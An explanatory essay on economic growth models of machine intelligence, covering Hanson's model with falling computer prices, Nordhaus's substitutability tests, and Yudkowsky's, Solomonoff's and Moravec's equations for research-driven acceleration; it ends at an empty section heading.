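# How AI research speed enters economic growth models of machine intelligence

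## Growth models, technology and computer prices

A growth model is a small set of equations that relates an economy's yearly output to its workers, machines and technology, and describes how these change over time. Since the 1990s a few economists have used such models to study machine intelligence, meaning computers able to replace human labour in most or all jobs, including research. They want to know how fast output would grow with machine intelligence and what would happen to wages. The answers depend largely on how quickly computers get cheaper.

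A modeller can take that price trend from historical data and use it as a fixed input. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, does this for its main results. But machines that can do every job can also design chips, perhaps faster than people can, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to fixed hardware trends for this reason. If the price path is fixed, AI researchers cannot affect it, so the model may not describe an economy that includes them.

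### Output, labour and capital

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs. Y is output per year, L is labour and K is capital, which includes machines, buildings and roads. An exact copy of a factory, staffed with the same kind of workers, makes as much as the original, so economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output (constant returns to scale).

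The most common choice is the Cobb-Douglas form,

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where A is the general level of technology. Take A = 1 and a = b = 0.5. An economy of 100 workers and 100 machines then makes 100 units a year. Give the same workers 400 machines and they make 200 units, so four times the machines yield only twice the output.

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. The exponents in the Cobb-Douglas form are elasticities, so with b = 0.5, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.5%. The exponents are also income shares. When firms compete, they pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, and with constant returns the workers as a group then receive the fraction a of total output.

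The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using about 10% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1, the value built into the Cobb-Douglas form. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) report that estimates for labour and capital have generally been below 1.

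Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. The rule of 70 converts between them: divide 70 by the yearly percentage growth to get the years needed to double. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so it doubles roughly every 35 years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, which Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, converts to 35% a year. (That is a continuous rate, compounding at every instant. Measured from one January to the next, the same growth comes to 41%.)

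### Why more machines are not enough

The Solow-Swan model, the standard starting point in growth theory, adds a rule for capital to the production function. People save part of their output and turn it into new machines, while old machines wear out. Suppose the economy of 100 workers saves 20% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. With 400 machines it makes 200 units, adds 40 machines and loses 20, so its capital grows by 5%. With 900 machines it adds 60 and loses 45. With 1,600 it adds 80 and loses 80, so it stops growing.

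Growth stops because wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. If people save more, growth still stops, but later. With a saving rate of 30%, it stops at 3,600 machines.

Better technology makes capital start growing again. If A doubles once the economy has settled at 1,600 machines and 400 units of output, output jumps to 800 units. Saving again exceeds wear, and capital grows until the economy has 6,400 machines and makes 1,600 units. Output quadruples when technology doubles because capital grows too. In general, the long-run growth rate of output per worker is the growth rate of A divided by (1 − b). *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes this multiplier. With b = 0.5, technology that improves by 1% a year supports growth of 2% a year.

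All of this assumes that machines cannot do the workers' jobs. If they can, each new machine also serves as a new worker, and the diminishing returns that halted growth need not set in. Trammell and Korinek show that accumulating capital alone can then keep output growing exponentially, even if technology stops improving. Machine intelligence therefore changes what capital can do in production and, separately, may change how fast technology improves. A model with a fixed computer price can fully represent the effect on production while omitting the effect on technology.

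### External and internal technology

In the basic Solow-Swan model, the modeller supplies the path of A, the level of technology. Economists call such technology exogenous because nothing in the model affects it. If saving doubled or the population halved, A would still have the same value in 2040.

Technology is endogenous when the model's own equations determine its rate of improvement. The improvement may come from research or from production experience, as when makers learn to build a product more cheaply the more of it they have built. Hanson tries the second in a variation on his main model.

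A single model can combine external and internal technology. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) projects the American economy to 2030. Its model uses external paths for the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it saves on each task. The general stock of ideas is internal, because research takes a share of output and AI raises output. The model omits important feedback between research and automation. The paper acknowledges that the model therefore cannot generate explosive growth and that its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

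*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the feedback. In its model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, which suggests that whether to treat technology as external or internal depends at least partly on the model's purpose and time horizon.

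### The research production function

To make technology internal, a modeller needs an equation that links research to progress. The usual one descends from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models of the time implied that economies with more research should grow faster, and Jones found that the record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. For computer hardware, his type of equation reads

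dQ/dt = δ × R^λ × Q^(1−β).

Q is hardware quality, the computing performance per unit of money, and dQ/dt is its improvement per unit of time. R is total research effort, human and machine, and δ is a scaling constant. Dividing dQ/dt by Q gives the growth rate of hardware quality, δ × R^λ × Q^(−β), which makes the exponents λ and β easier to interpret.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much the rate of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so λ is probably lower. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate. Even that may overstate how much very large research efforts would achieve. In a 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek also consider a version in which the rate of progress approaches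 a ceiling as the number of researchers grows, perhaps because some experiments must be done in sequence.

The parameter β measures diminishing returns, or how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a given research effort produces the same percentage improvement every year, and if β is 1, each doubling of Q halves the growth rate that the same effort can sustain. Jones estimates β at about 0.2 for chips, because the yearly percentage gain held steady from the early 1970s but took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period. For the American economy as a whole, he estimates about 3, assuming λ = 1. That assumption matters because researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from such data much better than either number alone.

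If research effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth of Q settles at λ × n / β. An 18-fold rise in research effort over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, and 7% divided by 0.2 gives back the 35% annual growth of chip density. Research drives progress in this model, but the long-run pace still depends on an external factor, the growth in the number of researchers, which for human researchers depends on population. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. AI researchers would make progress less dependent on population, since factories can make more of them.

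### Slowing, exponential and explosive growth

Whether a process that feeds on its own results speeds up or slows down depends on one exponent. Take the equation

dx/dt = x^p,

with x starting at 1. The growth rate of x is x^(p−1). It falls as x rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

| p | Solution | Time taken by the first three doublings | Kind of growth |
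|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x = (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | slowing |
| 1 | x = e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | exponential |
| 2 | x = 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | finite-time singularity |

With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time and x reaches infinity at t = 1. This is called a finite-time singularity. With a starting value of 1, it occurs at t = 1/(p − 1) for any p above 1, following the solution that Aghion and colleagues give. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before that date, when something it leaves out starts to limit growth.

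The cases are hard to tell apart early on, even with clean data covering a few doublings. With p = 1.1, the singularity arrives at t = 10, but the first doubling takes 0.67 units of time, compared with 0.69 for plain exponential growth.

In the research production function with a fixed research effort, p is 1 − β. Any positive β means that progress slows, and only a growing research effort has kept chips on an exponential path. Suppose that better hardware adds to the research effort, because the same money runs more AI researchers. If R rises in proportion to Q, then p rises by λ and may exceed 1. Technology would then show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that its growth rate would keep rising with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. A model with an external path for computer prices rules this out by assumption.

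Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. In their example of Type I, machines do no research, but production is fully automated and technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model.

### Three meanings of "faster research"

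People who say that AI will make research faster may mean that there will be more researchers, that each will think faster, or that each will be better at the work.

The exponent λ describes how much faster research progresses when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress about three times as fast.

Researcher speed, v, is how much thinking a researcher does per unit of calendar time, with a human at 1. A laboratory where everyone thinks ten times as fast does a year's work in about five weeks, provided its experiments keep up. Unlike a tenfold increase in staff, this speedup doesn't increase duplication of work. If the experiments don't keep up, the laboratory gains less. In that case, the quantity to watch is the generation time, which is the calendar time between an improved AI system and the next one it helps to build.

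Better researchers find ideas that others would miss, or waste less effort on dead ends. Human researchers can improve only so much. Jones supposes that each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, so twenty years of it raise productivity once, by a fixed factor, and the next generation has to start again from nothing. A copy of an AI system has everything the original learned, so it need not start again. Trammell and Korinek also point out that the average ability of human researchers may have fallen as research has expanded, whereas a laboratory can fill every post with copies of its most capable model.

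The research production function represents all of this with a single variable, R. Economists often count a better researcher as several ordinary ones, which is reasonable enough. Counting a fast researcher as several slow ones is more doubtful, because it applies the penalty for duplication to work that nobody duplicated.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | computer price: the cost of a unit of computer capital relative to other goods |
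| a, b, c | output shares: the exponents on labour, other capital and computers in Hanson's production function |
| Q | hardware quality: computing performance per unit of cost |
| S | software efficiency: the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given AI performance |
| R | research effort, human and machine |
| λ | parallelisation exponent |
| β | diminishing returns |
| v | researcher speed, with a human at 1 |

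P and Q are nearly inverse measures of the same thing. If a unit of computer capital means a fixed amount of computing performance, Q doubles whenever P halves. For software, S replaces Q in the research production function. An AI system that needs half the computing for the same performance has twice the software efficiency.

The original papers use several of these letters for other things. Hanson writes α, β and γ for the shares a, b and c, so his β is the share of ordinary capital and is unrelated to research. Aghion and colleagues usually use β for the fraction of tasks that machines have taken over. Hanson uses φ for the effect of production experience on general technology, while Jones, who writes the research equation in two ways, uses it for 1 − β. A φ of −2 in one paper and a β of 3 in another can therefore be the same estimate.

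## A growth model that takes falling computer prices as given

Robin Hanson's model extends the Solow-Swan economy by giving computers their own price and letting them do people's jobs. Hanson announced the first version of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998) on a mailing list on 30 September 1998, writing that growth rates could easily rise by a factor of ten or more, while wages might fall as fast as computer prices. The machines could be AI programs or "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains, because the equations only require that a machine can fill a worker's place. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the paper as a model of uploads and points out that it contains no agent smarter than existing humans.

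### Production and spending

Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function with three inputs,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c.

M is ordinary computer capital, the machines that help people work, and K is all other capital, including education and training. Labour is L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Because H and U are added together, a unit of machine labour is a perfect substitute for a unit of human labour. Ordinary computers enter the model separately, and having more of them makes each worker more productive. Computers can therefore help workers, as part of M, or replace them, as the source of U.

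Hanson sets a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only about 70%, instead of doubling it as the usual assumption of constant returns implies. In their simplified version of the model, Trammell and Korinek attribute the remaining share to land, which investment cannot increase.

People either consume output or turn it into capital:

Y = C + dK/dt + P × (dM/dt + dU/dt).

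C is consumption. A unit of output can become one unit of ordinary capital or 1/P units of computer capital, and the price P is the same whether the computer will help workers or replace them. New capital can be used immediately and never wears out. Hanson takes the paths of human population, general technology A and computer price P as given.

### When machines start to replace workers

Investors move their money between assets until every asset pays the same return, the interest rate I. A building that costs $1,000 must earn $50 a year if the interest rate is 5%. A computer that costs $1,000 must earn much more, because its owner also loses money as the price of new computers falls. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, so the computer must earn about $397 a year. If it earns less, investors do better to buy later.

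With f for the rate at which P falls, a unit of computer capital must earn (I + f) × P a year. This is the arbitrage condition on computer capital, and it also decides when machines take human jobs. Competition sets the human wage at aY/H, the output that one more worker would add. While that is below (I + f) × P, nobody buys a machine to do a person's work, and U stays at zero. Machines start to replace workers when

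aY/H = (I + f) × P.

With Hanson's numbers, the left side rises by 2.8% a year before the switch and the right side falls by 34.7%, so the gap between them closes at 37.5% a year. A machine that costs ten times a worker's wage is about six years from the switch, and one that costs a thousand times the wage is a little over 18 years from it. Trammell and Korinek note that the machines could have been feasible and perfect substitutes for people all along, but too expensive to use, so the switch doesn't require a new invention.

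### Growth before and after the switch

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent:

g = g_A + a × g_L + b × g_K + c × g_M.

The arbitrage conditions fix how fast capital grows. Ordinary capital earns bY/K. That has to match a constant interest rate, so K grows as fast as output. Ordinary computers earn cY/M, which has to fall along with P, so M grows at g + f. Before the switch all labour is human and grows with the population, at g_H. Putting these into the equation gives

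g = (g_A + a × g_H + c × f) / (1 − b − c).

After the switch, the earnings of labour must also fall with P, because investors would otherwise build more machine workers. Labour therefore grows at g + f, and

g = (g_A + (a + c) × f) / (1 − a − b − c).

Population has dropped out, since machines now fill any gap in the supply of labour. With population growing at 1.5% a year and general technology at 1%, growth before the switch is 2.07 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. After the switch it is 10.36 / 0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles in about 18 months. (From one January to the next, that is 57%.)

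| Source of growth | Before the switch, points per year | After the switch, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Human population | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falling computer price | 1.4 | 40.7 |
| Total | 4.3 | 45.0 |

Two changes in the formula produce the jump in growth. The weight on the falling computer price rises from 0.02 to 0.27, because computers now supply the labour as well. That alone would bring growth to about 22%. The denominator also shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, because investment can now increase the supply of labour, and higher output pays for more labour.

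Both changes matter much less if computers stop getting cheaper. With P constant, the same formulas give 2.9% growth before the switch and 4.3% after it. Replacing every worker with a machine then adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth. The remaining 40 points or so come from falling computer prices, a trend Hanson took from historical data.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises Hanson's result as growth at roughly the rate at which computing improves. That is accurate for his main example because 0.27 divided by 0.23 happens to be close to 1. Hanson also raises all three shares by 20%, so that they add up to 0.924, and lowers the growth of general technology to keep growth before the switch about the same. Growth after the switch is then about 150% a year, a doubling time of less than six months. The result is this sensitive because the formula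 divides by the small share left over for inputs that nobody can accumulate. If that share were zero, the formula would have no steady solution. As Trammell and Korinek point out, growth would then keep accelerating, in a Type I explosion.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate growth with constant returns to scale and no technological progress. Labour has an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and investment can increase both. They estimate that a machine that does one worker's job costs about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if people save at least a fifth of output. A low computer price is enough in this model, even if it falls no further. Whether explosive growth requires a falling price therefore depends heavily on returns to scale, which are hard to estimate for an economy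 that nobody has observed.

### Wages and the machine population

Before the switch, wages rise at the same rate as output per person, 2.8% a year. After it, a worker can earn no more than a machine that does the same job, so wages fall with P. Someone paid $50,000 at the switch would earn $25,000 two years later and less than $1,600 after ten years. A rapid rise in interest rates could hold wages up for a while, because it makes machines more expensive to own, but interest rates are constant once growth is steady. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on.

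The supply of machine labour grows at g + f, or about 80% a year, so it doubles about every ten months. Ten years after the switch, the economy produces 90 times as much output with nearly 3,000 times as much labour, so output per unit of labour has fallen to about 1/32 of its former level. Machine workers multiply until an additional one barely covers its own cost, which Hanson compares to Thomas Malthus's argument that population growth would keep wages near subsistence.

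If humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers owe, income per person rises by more than 40% a year even as wages collapse. People who live on wages alone are ruined, but the model does not track who owns what, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people that would be.

The wage result depends on machines being able to do every job. Hanson considers an economy in which customers insist on human service for some things, so human labour keeps a share of 0.05. Growth after the switch is then moderately slower, at 31% a year (a doubling time of 27 months), and wages rise almost as fast as output instead of falling. Trammell and Korinek find an intermediate case, in which technology improves ordinary equipment but not the machines that replace workers. The supply of labour then grows no faster than output, and wages stagnate.

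### Machines taking over one job at a time

In the simple model, computers go from doing none of the human jobs to competing for all of them on a single day. In Hanson's second version, the change is gradual. This version has a continuum of jobs that complement one another, ordered by how much better a human is at each job than a unit of computer capital. Computers do the jobs where the human advantage is small, and people do the rest. The job at the border between the two groups changes as computers get cheaper.

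Let j be the fraction of jobs on the computers' side of the border, and z the human advantage in the border job. The ratio of computers to people at work is then

M/H = z × j / (1 − j).

Labour and computers now split a fixed share of output. If that share is 0.27, as in the simple example, then c = 0.27 × j and a = 0.27 × (1 − j). The growth formula from before the switch still applies with these shares.

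| Fraction of jobs done by computers | Yearly growth, with the border held still |
|---|---|
| 7.4% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 100% | 45% |

The first row reproduces the simple model's shares from before the switch. The movement of the border adds to growth as well. If computers take over half of all jobs in four years, this adds another 8 to 11 points during those years. (Hanson's printed equation has a further term that slows growth early on, but it doesn't follow from his production function when one differentiates it directly.)

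Computers can take over jobs quickly. In Hanson's example, the human advantage triples between the job a quarter of the way along the line and the job three quarters of the way along. For the border to move that far, computers have to become three times cheaper relative to human wages. As it moves, people crowd into a third as many jobs, which cuts their wages to a third relative to output per person. Output per person therefore has to rise ninefold relative to computer prices. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, that takes four years.

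Wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than the human share of jobs shrinks. Eventually they fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless the human advantage in some jobs has no upper limit. This version can therefore reproduce the long period in which computers raised wages. The fall in wages also comes with some warning, because growth has already doubled by the time computers do a quarter of the jobs.

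A third version separates hardware from software. A machine worker needs both, but only hardware gets cheaper, while software costs as much as any other capital. Hanson concludes that his results survive this change. Their direction does, but their size depends on how much of a machine worker's cost is hardware. If hardware is half the cost, the weight on the falling price drops from 0.27 to 0.135, and growth after a complete takeover is about 25% a year. Hanson suggests representing cheaper software as a human advantage that shrinks over time, but the model would again take the rate of that change as given.

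### Where speed could enter

A reader of the first version objected that machine intelligence would change how well firms use their capital, because artificial managers could assess plans faster and more thoroughly than people. In one of several replies titled *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) said this sounded "well modeled by a reduction in the price of computation", which his model already included.

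For ordinary production this works. Suppose that a machine worker runs at speed v, with a human at 1, and that its output rises in proportion. Labour becomes

L = H + v × U,

and a machine that works twice as fast counts as two units of labour. For an investor, doubling v is the same as halving the price of a machine worker. The switch comes about 1.85 years earlier, because the gap between wages and machine costs was closing at 37.5% a year anyway. At any date after the switch, output is about 2.1 times what it would have been. The growth rate is still 45%.

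A machine worker that runs a thousand times as fast brings the switch forward by 18 years but leaves growth after the switch at 45% a year. Speed would change that rate only if it kept rising. If v grew by 10% a year, growth after the switch would be about 11 percentage points higher, but the modeller would also have to specify the path of v.

Research is different because it produces better technology, and no equation connects U or v to the paths of A and P. Machine workers in this economy can do any job, including chip design. At a thousand times human speed, they would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but P would still take two years to halve, as it did when people designed the chips.

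### Why Hanson kept technology external

Hanson knew he was leaving this out. The reader who raised the point about artificial managers had also suggested that internal growth models might suit an economy with AI better. Hanson (1998) replied that economists agreed less about how to model internal growth, and that such models can produce a wider range of growth rates. He wanted to avoid the accusation that he had "cooked" the large speedup in his results. Two days later, he added that he meant the external version more as a lower bound on growth than as "the closest model to reality", and that simple models are easier to compare and evaluate (Hanson, 1998). The paper's one variant with internal technology gives far more dramatic results.

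The defence is reasonable with respect to feedback. The model's 45% growth does not depend on AI speeding up research, and growth will be higher if machine researchers make hardware improve faster than the historical trend. But 45% is a lower bound only if that trend continues. If chips approach physical limits and P stops falling, the same equations give 4.3%. Assuming that factories can produce any number of machine workers immediately also raises the estimate, though Erdil and Besiroglu find in their model that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

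### Nordhaus and the role of substitutability

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built a model that also treats improvements in computing as given but reaches fast growth in a different way. He first circulated it in 2015 and later published it as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021). He uses "singularity" to mean a boundary beyond which growth rises rapidly because improvements in information technology cascade through the economy.

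In his main example, the supply of labour is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, a rate that nothing in the economy affects. The production function has no machine workers. The important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, a little above the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017) calls this substitutability the key question for the hypothesis.

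A small difference in the elasticity has large effects once capital becomes very abundant. In an example economy, 100 workers and 100 machines make 100 units of output, with income split equally between labor and capital. Then only the number of machines increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10,000 machines | Output with 1,000,000 machines | Capital's share of income with 1,000,000 machines |
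|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 198 | 200 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 1,670 | 65,200 | 86% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 200 units, because the workers become a bottleneck and collect nearly all the income. At 1.25, output has no ceiling and gradually becomes proportional to the machines, and people can reinvest it in more machines. Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate then approaches the saving rate multiplied by the productivity of capital. Since that productivity rises by 10% a year, the growth rate eventually doubles about every seven years, which is also a Type I explosion.

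Wages rise in Nordhaus's model and fall in Hanson's. In the table's last row, labour's share of income drops from 50% to 14%, but the wage per worker is nearly 180 times higher than at the start, because each worker has so much capital to work with. Trammell and Korinek trace the difference between the models to the elasticity of substitution. As long as it is finite, more capital makes labour more valuable. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, and as they multiply, a fixed input such as land becomes scarce relative to all labour, which lowers wages.

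Nordhaus also considers substitution by consumers. If people readily replace other goods with computer-made ones, they shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, and consumption growth rises towards the growth rate of computing. If they don't, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of computing raises the quantity people buy by only about 5%, so they spend less on it.

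### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus then asked whether data showed the economy moving towards either kind of singularity. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists them, his six indicators are:

- an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1
- rising productivity growth
- a rising capital share of income
- a rising ratio of capital to output
- a rising share of information capital
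- a rising amount of productivity growth that standard accounts miss

Hanson discussed an early version of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. By his account, four of six predictions failed because the best estimates had the opposite sign, and estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital were also below 1. The other two predictions matched the data and implied that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the 2017 draft and the published paper.

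The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the exercise every month with American data, using twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. On 1 July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. The strong ones were the capital share of income and the share of software and research in private fixed assets. Both were already rising before the current AI systems existed, and the test compares them with their fitted level in 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can be rated "strong". Output and productivity growth were near their usual levels. Hanson had cited a projection, based on the history of world growth, that the economy would be doubling every one to two years from around 2025.

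The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. Capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio, but an economy driven by machines would eventually get more output from each unit of capital, which would lower it. The lab also dropped the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to measure consistently.

Even perfect measurements might give little notice of the switch that Hanson describes. In his simple model, growth and income shares are constant until the switch, so Nordhaus's tests would show nothing unusual just before it. The cost of a machine worker relative to a wage does change beforehand, but none of the six indicators measures it. The transition would be easier to detect in his model with a continuum of jobs, because the computers' share of income and the growth rate both rise as the border between human and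 machine jobs moves.

An elasticity below 1 in past data may not rule out explosive growth either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data, which makes capital more productive at particular tasks and lets it take over new ones. Capital and labour are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks themselves can be strong complements, so capital may not look like a good substitute for labour in the economy as a whole at any given moment. If capital can grow through investment, output in the equations still becomes infinite at a finite date, while wages stagnate in the long run. Nordhaus needed an elasticity above 1 because technology in his model only made existing capital more productive, whereas in this model automation also keeps expanding the set of tasks that capital can do.

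## The objection that faster engineers would speed up hardware progress

In Hanson's model, machine engineers who think a thousand times as fast as people still need two years to halve the price of computers. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this can't be right, because engineers improve computers and faster engineers should improve them faster.

### Calendar time and research time

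Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. People also use the name for similar trends in the speed and price of computing, and Yudkowsky takes computing speed to double every 18 months. He supposes that chips get harder to improve along some underlying curve, and that engineers move along it by accumulating knowledge. Their progress then depends on how much research they have done, and time matters only because it limits how much research people can do.

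For human engineers, 18 months on the calendar contain 18 months of research. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, pointed out that past data therefore fit two laws equally well: speed may double every 18 months, or it may double with every 18 months of research. The two laws give different predictions once engineers run as software on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research take 9 months, and the 18 months after that take 4.5. The total is

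18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

so infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

This series keeps the engineers at a constant speed until each doubling is complete. If they move to better chips continuously, a differential equation describes their progress. Let y be the research time accumulated so far, in units that make computer speed equal to e^y. Human engineers accumulate research time at a constant rate. Engineers who run on the computers accumulate it at the speed of the computers, so

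dy/dt = e^y.

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the starting point fixes the constant C. Computer speed is then 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at t = C. If doublings originally took 18 months, C is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months.

| Computer speed, relative to the start | Human engineers | Engineers who speed up after each doubling | Engineers who speed up continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
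| 4 | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8 | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 1,024 | 15 years | just under 36 months | just under 26 months |

In the stepwise version, the tenth doubling takes about a day. Yudkowsky doesn't believe such figures, which require assuming that the whole economy runs on the new chips, that robots speed up along with minds, and that physical limits remain far away. He claims only that if researchers can use better chips to think faster, progress should be much faster than the old trend.

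The argument doesn't depend on Moore's law being exponential either. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky supposes that human engineers would at some point get stuck for ten years before their next success. Engineers running a hundred times as fast would do the same ten years of research in about five weeks.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of induction, had published a similar model decades earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considers a community of computer scientists, some human and some artificial, whose size N starts at 1. It spends money at a constant rate E on computers that work as additional scientists. With Q for hardware quality,

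dN/dt = E × Q and (dQ/dt) / Q = k × N.

The first equation gives the number of artificial scientists that the money buys. The second makes the growth rate of hardware quality proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff sets k at 0.173, so that Q doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size and every two years if it is twice as large.

For any positive E, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. E = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting prices, buys as much capacity as the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that reaching infinity takes 4.62 years for E = 1, 11.11 years for E = 0.1 and 21.51 years for E = 0.01. Direct integration puts each date about a tenth of a year earlier. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

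Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring the total down to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year after that corresponds to E = 0.1. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought that growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years was very likely. His artificial scientists outnumber human ones but work no faster, and the equations do not account for duplicated work.

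The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much the result depends on exponential progress. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts with "world knowledge" W and supposes that each addition to it multiplies computer speed, so that speed is e^W. Humans alone add to W at a constant rate of 1, which produces an ordinary Moore's law. If computers contribute in proportion to their speed, then

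dW/dt = 1 + e^W.

For a long time the computers' contribution is too small to notice, and speed follows the usual exponential trend. Once computers contribute as much as people, speed reaches infinity within one ordinary doubling time, or 18 months at Yudkowsky's pace. A steady historical trend is therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration.

Moravec thought it too optimistic to make speed an exponential function of knowledge, since new discoveries often make older ones obsolete. With slower functions, he still found a singularity when speed rose with the square of knowledge, but only exponential growth when speed rose in proportion to knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he located the boundary more precisely. The equation dx/dt = x gives exponential growth, and any higher power of x gives a singularity. There is a narrow range of cases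 between them, such as dx/dt = x × (1 + log x), where x grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm in that equation produces a singularity.

The philosopher Toby Ord restates this in terms of successive generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes 18 months to develop, and each later one takes 18 months divided by the speed of the machines doing the work. If speeds rise as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total is 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) months, which grows without limit. Ten generations take 53 months and a hundred take 93. If speeds rise as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total never exceeds 30 months. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the total is finite only if the speed of the nth generation grows at least slightly faster than n × log n × log log n, with further logarithms continuing the pattern.

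So the singularity in these models requires much less hardware progress than an exponential Moore's law, but it does require development times to shrink towards zero. Slow experiments and factories may prevent that.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky takes his general argument against fixed trends from macroeconomics. The Phillips curve is an observed relation in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Economists had measured it while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another. He said that to predict the effect of a policy change, economists should model the preferences, technology and constraints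 that produce the relation.

Moore's law was measured while engineers' brains ran at a constant speed. Replacing those engineers with software would change one of the causes of the trend, so Yudkowsky wants a model of how research effort and accumulated knowledge produce better chips. He also speculates that the trend may have been steady partly because Intel adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. If so, the difficulty of improving chips could have been much more irregular than the trend.

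The critique gives a good reason to doubt that the price path would stay the same, but it doesn't establish what should replace it. The equation dy/dt = e^y assumes that the old relation between research time and computer speed would still hold for engineers who think millions of times as fast. This is also an extrapolation, though it ties progress to research time, which is a more plausible cause than calendar time.

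### Hanson's case for measured trends

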